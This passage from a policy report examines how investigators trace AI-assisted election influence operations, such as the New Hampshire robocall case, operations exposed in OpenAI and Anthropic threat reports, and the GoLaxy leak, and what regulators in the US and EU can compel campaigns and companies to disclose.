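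The other proceedings had mixed results. Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a consent decree acknowledging that the calls could have intimidated voters (reproduced in League of Women Voters, 2025). According to the League, a federal court entered a default judgment against Kramer, who never appeared in that case. New Hampshire also charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Prosecutors accused him of suggesting that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*).

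Kramer had admitted creating the calls, so doubt about who was behind them can hardly explain his acquittal. Investigators can trace a message and still lose the case if the conduct they have proved does not fit the offence. None of these proceedings tested the evidence against a defendant who denied involvement.

### What AI companies' threat reports show

The FCC could compel people to produce documents, but an AI company can investigate only what its own customers do. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two groups whose accounts OpenAI had banned, one operating from Russia and one from Iran.

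The Russian group worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. It used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it generate campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports described the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators discussed pay scales, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that they controlled the centre, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). That inference is reasonable, since an outside observer would have little reason to set the staff's wages.

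The evidence about the sponsor was much weaker. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a reported successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, far more than about any other Russian organisation. An employee might do that, but so might a competitor or a job applicant. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to any organisation.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names. OpenAI thought the group resembled a commercial firm working for clients but could not identify it. Antoniuk (2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*) reports that OpenAI did not name the publications either.

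Outsiders could still check some of this. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, about a fifth of OpenAI's total, in the Middle East Monitor, which has since removed the authors' pages. The Russian operators had also claimed that they used a fake official email to trick schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event, and a Polish report about it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament.

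This confirms that the articles and the event existed, but not who was behind them, because OpenAI holds the prompts and account data that link them to Russia and Iran. OpenAI warned that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' reports are better evidence of who did the work than of what it achieved.

The fake institute in OpenAI's August 2026 report, the International Burke Institute, was easier for outsiders to examine. It claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, a test that anyone could repeat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute listed at least three current or former council experts, none of whom had heard of it.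 A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

The companies also have a stake in what they report. OpenAI's June report concerned Chinese campaigns against data centres and OpenAI, and the company would benefit if the public associated such criticism with China. To its credit, OpenAI stated that most of the posts drew little or no engagement, and it rated the second campaign at the bottom of a six-point impact scale.

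Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO reports that it includes nine influence operations from places including Russia, Iran, Turkey and Africa, and that some groups built hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's. Anthropic says it may see an operation "while the operation is still being built". This could solve the problem of expired logs, because the company would have the evidence before the first message went out.

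In its January 2025 report on misuse of its Gemini models, Google attributed three-quarters of the use by influence operations it had identified to Iranian groups. Like the 30 operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, this figure covers only what a company detected among its own users, so it is a poor guide to how active each country is.

The table shows how far each investigation got. In the five OpenAI cases, the model and account are known because OpenAI started by investigating its own customers.

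| Case | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robocall | Steve Kramer | Kramer, by his own account |
| Social Research Center | Unnamed people, apparently in Russia | Unknown |
| Fake journalists | Probably a commercial firm, apparently in Iran | Unknown |
| International Burke Institute | Unnamed people, very likely in Russia | Unknown |
| Data centre campaign | Probably a team at a private Chinese company | Probably provincial-level government clients, unnamed |
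| Tariff campaign | Probably people supporting Chinese state interests | Not established |

These operations show how investigators can trace people who use AI, but none appears to have used voters' personal data to write to them individually, so they are not examples of AI-personalised microtargeting.

### The GoLaxy documents

The clearest published description of a system for AI-personalised political microtargeting came from a leak. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described about 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, its system collects social media data, builds psychological profiles of individuals, and sends them tailored messages through realistic fake accounts. GoLaxy had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000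 other American public figures.

The documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied running bot networks or doing election-related work, and the researchers had no evidence that it had used the system in the United States.

A genuine leaked document can still contain exaggerated claims. A company would describe its system as powerful whether or not it worked, so a sales pitch is weak evidence that the product worked. The ICO similarly suspected SCL of exaggerating in its marketing. The profiles are better evidence, because GoLaxy would have had to collect data to produce them. They show that it had gathered material it could use to tailor messages, but not that it sent any.

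To prove that the profiles were used, an investigator would need evidence from recipients, such as messages that reached the people profiled and matched what GoLaxy had recorded about them. Logs from the fake accounts, or a client's report on a completed campaign, would also help. If investigators ever collect suspicious messages sent to members of Congress, they could use the profiles to test for tailoring without guessing which traits the sender knew.

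### False flags, resellers and local models

Some evidence is easy to fake because the operator chooses it. The New Hampshire caller ID pointed to a Biden supporter, and in Hungary anonymous pages posed as supporters of small opposition parties. An operator could also write prompts in Russian, imitate another group's slogans or pay for a service in a rival's name. A clue is stronger evidence if faking it would have taken a lot of money or work, or if the operator did not expect anyone to see it. For example, months of internal reports about wages are hard to explain as a decoy.

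Attempts to hide clues are also informative. The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian, yet an article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. An impostor who wanted people to blame Russia could have planted that word, but would have had little reason to privately ask ChatGPT to conceal the connection.

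Resellers add companies between a message and its operator. If a texting vendor uses one account with an AI company to serve 50 campaigns, the AI company may see only the vendor, and investigators would need the vendor's logs to find out which campaign a conversation belonged to. A watermark that identified the account would also lead only to the vendor. In New Hampshire, investigators reached Kramer through three companies because each one knew its customer and answered when asked. A reseller abroad that takes anonymous payments might be unable to identify its customer or respond to investigators.

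An operator who runs a model on their own computer leaves no AI account to find. OpenAI reported in June that Chinese "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weight models run locally. The groups that American AI companies catch may therefore be the less careful ones, or those that chose a better model over a more private one.

Uncertainty accumulates when each step depends on the one before. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure of the model, 90% sure of the account if the model is right, 80% sure of the operator if the account is right, and 60% sure of the sponsor if the operator is right. The probability that all four are correct is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 41%. An announcement that a government was behind a message can sound as certain as the identification of the model, even though the evidence is weaker and the company can confirm the model from its own records.

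A later step does not depend on an earlier one if it has its own evidence. If Pindrop had named the wrong voice tool, the case against Kramer would have been just as strong, because the carriers' records and his emails did not depend on which tool was used. Finding the sponsor also does not show that AI wrote the message. If the invented committee used a local model, proof that AI wrote its texts would probably have to come from its own files or staff.

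## What oversight bodies can obtain and what they lack

The FCC could trace the New Hampshire robocall because American law let it order companies to produce records. Other authorities have similar powers, but each can use them only to enforce its own rules. So whether an authority can obtain a prompt, a voter file or a texting vendor's logs depends on which rule the campaign may have broken.

### Data protection authorities

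European data protection authorities have the widest access to evidence of tailoring, because a voter file and a prompt about a 62-year-old retired nurse both contain personal data. Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority demand any information it needs from the campaign, which is the data controller, and from processors, the companies that handle data for the campaign. An AI company or texting vendor that serves business customers is normally a processor, so an authority could demand information from it directly.

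The authority sets the deadline for handing over information. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets the ICO demand urgent information within 24 hours and makes it an offence to destroy records to avoid handing them over. Appeals can cancel out the benefit of a short deadline, as the AfD's appeals in Berlin have shown.

Recipients also have rights under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and to know where it came from, normally within a month. If the retired nurse lived in Europe, she could find out whether the committee's file recorded her job, but only if she knew who had sent the text.

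Data protection law can also work against investigators. The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, so a party that erases its prompts the day after the vote can defend that as good practice. An AI-written message that uses no personal data falls outside these authorities' remit. The United States has no general federal data protection authority, so the invented committee would face no equivalent demand.

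### Electoral commissions

Under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, Britain's Electoral Commission can demand documents from parties and registered campaigners. Once it reasonably suspects an offence, it can demand them from anyone else, which could include a texting vendor or an AI company. Parties must submit invoices above £200 with their spending returns, but the biggest spenders have six months after the vote to do so.

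Investigations take much longer. The Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000 in July 2018, two years after the Brexit referendum, partly for failing to comply with a demand for information. Its maximum fine for a single offence was £20,000. In July 2025 the government proposed raising this to £500,000, in the plans behind its Representation of the People Bill of 2026. A larger fine would make withholding records more expensive, but it could not recover prompts that nobody was required to keep.

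The FEC can subpoena documents, but four of its six commissioners must first vote to investigate. It has had fewer than four members for long periods, including one that began in May 2025. During these periods it still receives and publishes spending reports but cannot open investigations.

Even a full commission would struggle to get the prompts. After a complaint, the FEC has to notify the accused committee and give it 15 days to respond before voting. If someone complained about the invented committee a week after the election, the FEC could vote no earlier than 22 days after the election. By then, prompts the committee wrote ten days before the election would be 32 days old, and the model provider's default logs would have expired.

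The Stored Communications Act also limits what the FEC can obtain. Prosecutors can use a warrant to get the wording of messages from the company that stores them, but the FEC, as a civil agency, cannot get a warrant and would normally have to demand the texts from the committee itself. It is less settled whether the Act covers an AI company's prompt logs.

The FEC also needs a violation to investigate, and no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose that a model wrote their texts. In September 2024 the commission declined to write special rules for AI, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

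### Telecoms regulators

Telecoms regulators are the fastest of these bodies. American phone companies have 24 hours to answer requests to trace suspected illegal calls. In the robocall case, the FCC had the consultant's name within 17 days.

The FCC can subpoena texting vendors and carriers, but only to enforce communications law. False caller ID and unwanted robocalls break its rules, but an AI-written text sent from a properly registered number under the sponsor's real name generally does not, however precisely the committee has tailored it. In Britain, the ICO enforces the rules on unsolicited marketing texts, including those from political parties, so one body can examine both how a text was sent and the personal data used for it.

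### Platform regulators

Article 40(1) of the DSA lets the European Commission and the regulator in the country where a platform is based require the platform to provide, by a reasonable deadline they set, the data they need to check that it complies with the Act. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in a count by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, because many technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

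Complaints from the public can prompt these demands. X went to court to stop Coimisiún na Meán from passing information in complaints to its supervisory unit, but in October 2026 the Irish High Court ruled for the regulator (O'Loughlin, 2026, *Elon Musk's X loses High Court challenge*). The unit may also keep complaints to help identify later breaches. This could help with microtargeting, since one voter's complaint about an odd advert proves little until similar complaints arrive.

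These powers cover only the largest services, so they don't extend to companies like Convos or Twilio. ChatGPT is partly covered because it is now designated as a search engine, and it has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. But a script that sends 50,000 prompts straight to an OpenAI model does not use that search engine, so the prompts probably fall outside the designation. Anthropic's Claude has not been designated.

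Regulators may use data obtained under Article 40(1) only to check compliance with the DSA. If the Commission, while examining Meta, found the voter list uploaded to target an advert, it could not simply pass the list to an election authority.

### American state agencies

State attorneys general can usually subpoena companies and sue them. Their powers vary by state, and enforcing a subpoena against an AI company in another state may require going to a court there.

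Election boards are weaker, and Gueorguieva and colleagues note that they often lack the technical capacity to monitor new campaign technology. Most state laws on AI in elections apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote, and nearly all cover only deceptive content. Under these laws, an agency has no grounds to demand information about a truthful text on a hospital closure, even if an AI model wrote it using the recipient's personal data.

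### What researchers can request under Article 40

Researchers in the EU have a separate right to platform data. Article 40(12) of the DSA covers access to publicly visible information for academics and non-profit groups that are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep data secure. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the December 2025 decision against X established that a platform cannot use high prices to restrict this access or ban scraping by contract. X has since promised free access for eligible researchers. This access helps researchers collect public posts, but it does not show who received which advert, because that information is not public.

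Article 40(4) covers data that platforms do not publish. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that applicants must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, and publish their results free of charge. Election authorities and newspapers do not qualify. Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides, normally within 80 working days. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

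The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers can request. Several match the gaps in public ad archives:

| Data named in the regulation | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Targeting of adverts and profiling | Interests and list-based audiences missing from public entries |
| Which content individual users saw | Which variant reached which kind of person |
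| Records of content the platform moderated, including accounts | Adverts that platforms removed, as in Hungary and Cyprus |
| Results of the platform's tests of new features | Whether a change in the delivery algorithm skewed audiences |

The regulation does not name message variants, but a record of what each user saw would be of little use without the version shown. A platform cannot refuse just because the data is commercially sensitive, though the regulator may then impose stricter conditions on access. The platform can object that the data does not exist, so researchers cannot get a prompt that an advertiser wrote elsewhere or a variant that the platform has deleted.

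Researchers had obtained no data under Article 40(4) by the autumn of 2026. In Coimisiún na Meán's 2025 survey, 103 researchers planned a total of 602 requests in the first year. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after applications opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a conference talk that September that regulators had not yet approved any requests, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

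Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one of the first refusals. Their team wanted to study how payments to influencers and live streaming had amplified candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the applicants were researchers. All three worked at Dutch universities, but they had submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator could not accept.

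Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves as much as the system. They now see an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff, and they say they applied before much of the official guidance existed. Later applicants should do better, but the timetable would remain a problem even if every application succeeded. If researchers had made a request the day after the Cypriot election of May 2026, the regulator's deadline would have fallen in mid-September, and the platform could then have asked for changes or mediation.

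Cross-platform campaigns are even harder to study because, according to Bruns, researchers need a separate application for each platform. The right also covers only risks in the EU, so it would not help anyone studying the American midterms. Britain has no equivalent scheme in operation. Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that an expert group found "significant barriers" to such research there.

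Article 40 is therefore better suited to learning how common tailoring is than to investigating one campaign. When a case has a legal deadline, a regulator cannot rely on researchers to find the evidence.

### Following the records from voter data to payment

The fictional committee's records show the limits of oversight bodies' powers. The table compares US and EU law, assuming that the committee sent text messages.

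| Record | Duty to keep it in the United States | Duty to keep it in the EU | Body best placed to demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter file | None specific to targeting | Yes for online adverts, with no set period | Data protection authority, in Europe |
| Prompts | None | Perhaps, as part of the targeting records | Data protection authority, in Europe |
| All 50,000 texts | None | Campaign details for seven years, arguably not every text | The authority that enforces the TTPA |
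| Conversation logs | None | None specific to conversations | Data protection authority, in Europe |
| Routing of calls and texts | Billing details for toll calls | Varies by country | Telecoms regulator |
| Payments | Three years | Seven years for vendors | Electoral commission, or the authority that enforces the TTPA |

No body in the table sees every record. In the United States, the FEC would see the committee's payments and the FCC could trace its texts, but neither has an obvious reason to ask for the voter file. The EU comes closer, because the TTPA covers vendors as well as sponsors. Calabrese (2026), in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, lists political consultancies, copywriters, advertising technology companies and data brokers among the businesses it covers. But the TTPA exempts "purely ancillary services", and a general messaging company or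 AI provider might claim that exemption. The authority in charge also differs between EU countries.

Spending reports are the most durable record, but they often trace the money only as far as a consultancy. *Breaking Blackout Black Boxes* (Brennen and Perault, 2021) estimates that American campaigns sent 94% of their advertising money through consultancies in the last month of the 2020 election. Federal law did not require campaigns to report how the consultancies then spent it. Campaigns also used vague labels for purchases of Facebook adverts, such as "digital advertising", "web ads" or "ads".

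Five years later, Gueorguieva and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for spending on AI. Campaigns can report AI software together with other technology, and those that use free tools have no spending on them to report.

### Testing the proposed remedies

An ad archive could store each version of an advert separately, with its own targeting and audience figures. TikTok's commitments to the European Commission partly do this by requiring the company to show each advert in full as it appeared to users. With such an archive, an investigator could test whether the committee's 5,000 Facebook adverts showed different texts to different groups, even if Meta's system had chosen which text to show. The archive would not contain the committee's text messages, which no platform published, or show whether a model had written anything.

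Lawmakers could require texting vendors and AI companies to keep political customers' messages and prompts for a fixed period after an election. Thirty days is clearly too short, but two years would have covered the German complaints, which noyb filed 18 months after the vote. The requirement would not apply to a committee running its own open-weight model.

Requiring sponsors to keep the messages they send would close that gap. American political committees already have to keep receipts, and a law could extend that duty to their messages. A committee might delete embarrassing messages from its file, but investigators could check the file against recipients' phones. If a committee removed 10% of its texts and investigators collected 30 from random recipients, the chance that at least one would be missing from the file is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

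Authorities can already use the Stored Communications Act to require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and they can extend this period once. That gives them enough time to prepare a subpoena, if they make the request before the provider deletes the records.

Gueorguieva and colleagues propose that campaigns disclose itemised AI spending. This would help identify vendors such as Convos, especially if it also covered consultants' subcontracts. Brennen and Perault recommend amending the FEC's Advisory Opinion 1983-25 so that campaigns have to disclose those subcontracts. They also want standard spending categories and vendor names.

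But writing the messages may cost too little to appear in any report. Suppose each of the committee's 50,000 prompts has 200 tokens and each reply has 60. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the prompts cost $30 and the replies $45. The $75 total is well below the $200 above which the FEC requires a receipt. A rule based on spending would therefore cover the delivery of the texts but not the use of the model. Asking whether a model wrote individual messages, whatever it cost, would avoid this.

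**Reporting the target audience.** Washington State requires companies that sell political advertising to open their records to the public. Digital platforms' records must describe the audiences targeted and reached, so far as the company collects that information in its normal business. The same rules apply to adverts with synthetic media. This addresses the gap in Meta's American archive, but it would do little about the committee's texts, because the texting company received only phone numbers and finished messages. It could honestly describe the audience as 50,000 voters in one district.

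Google and Facebook stopped selling state and local political adverts in Washington State in 2018 rather than comply with its disclosure rules. Political adverts continued to appear on Facebook, and in October 2022 a judge fined Meta almost $25 million for failing to provide the required records. Proposals in Congress are narrower. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, a bill that Representative Shontel Brown proposed in October 2026 would require labels on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates, but not on text.

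### Privacy, political speech and cost

Keeping more records means keeping more personal information about voters. A log of conversations with a texting agent could reveal someone's health, religion and voting intentions, and thieves or a hostile government could misuse it. In May 2025 the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy, and the order ended that September. European courts are also sceptical of blanket retention. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep data on everyone's communications.

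A narrower duty would reduce the risk. It could cover only political customers, expire after a fixed period and require a court order for access. Before the vote, sponsors could also give the election authority a digital fingerprint of their message file, but not the file itself. Anyone who later obtained the file could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. An advert written for one retired nurse in a small town could identify her, so a public archive could remove such details and reserve the full version for investigators.

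Free speech is a bigger obstacle in the United States. In 2019, in *Washington Post v. McManus*, a federal appeals court ruled against a Maryland law that required news websites to publish and keep records about the political adverts they carried. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2839, California's law on deceptive election deepfakes. But the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for campaigns themselves in *Citizens United* in 2010. A law requiring sponsors to keep their own messages therefore seems more likely to survive than one that regulates publishers or bans content, though no court has tested such a law.

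There is evidence of a different harm to speech in Europe. Calabrese reports that some civil society groups have had Facebook campaigns frozen since the TTPA took effect, and that others have had to change "support women's rights" to "celebrate women's rights". The TTPA requires little of these groups, and most of the harm comes from the platforms' own bans. This only partly excuses the law, since lawmakers have to consider how companies will react. A duty on sponsors to keep records would give platforms less reason to leave the market than a duty on platforms to verify and publish everything.

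Small campaigns would find the paperwork harder than storing the records. At two kilobytes for each prompt and its reply, the committee's 50,000 records would take up about 100 megabytes. A town council candidate who uses a chatbot to write 40 letters should not need a lawyer. Exemptions usually depend on campaign spending, but a model can write 50,000 individual messages for $75. A threshold based on the number of recipients would exempt the council candidate and still cover the committee.
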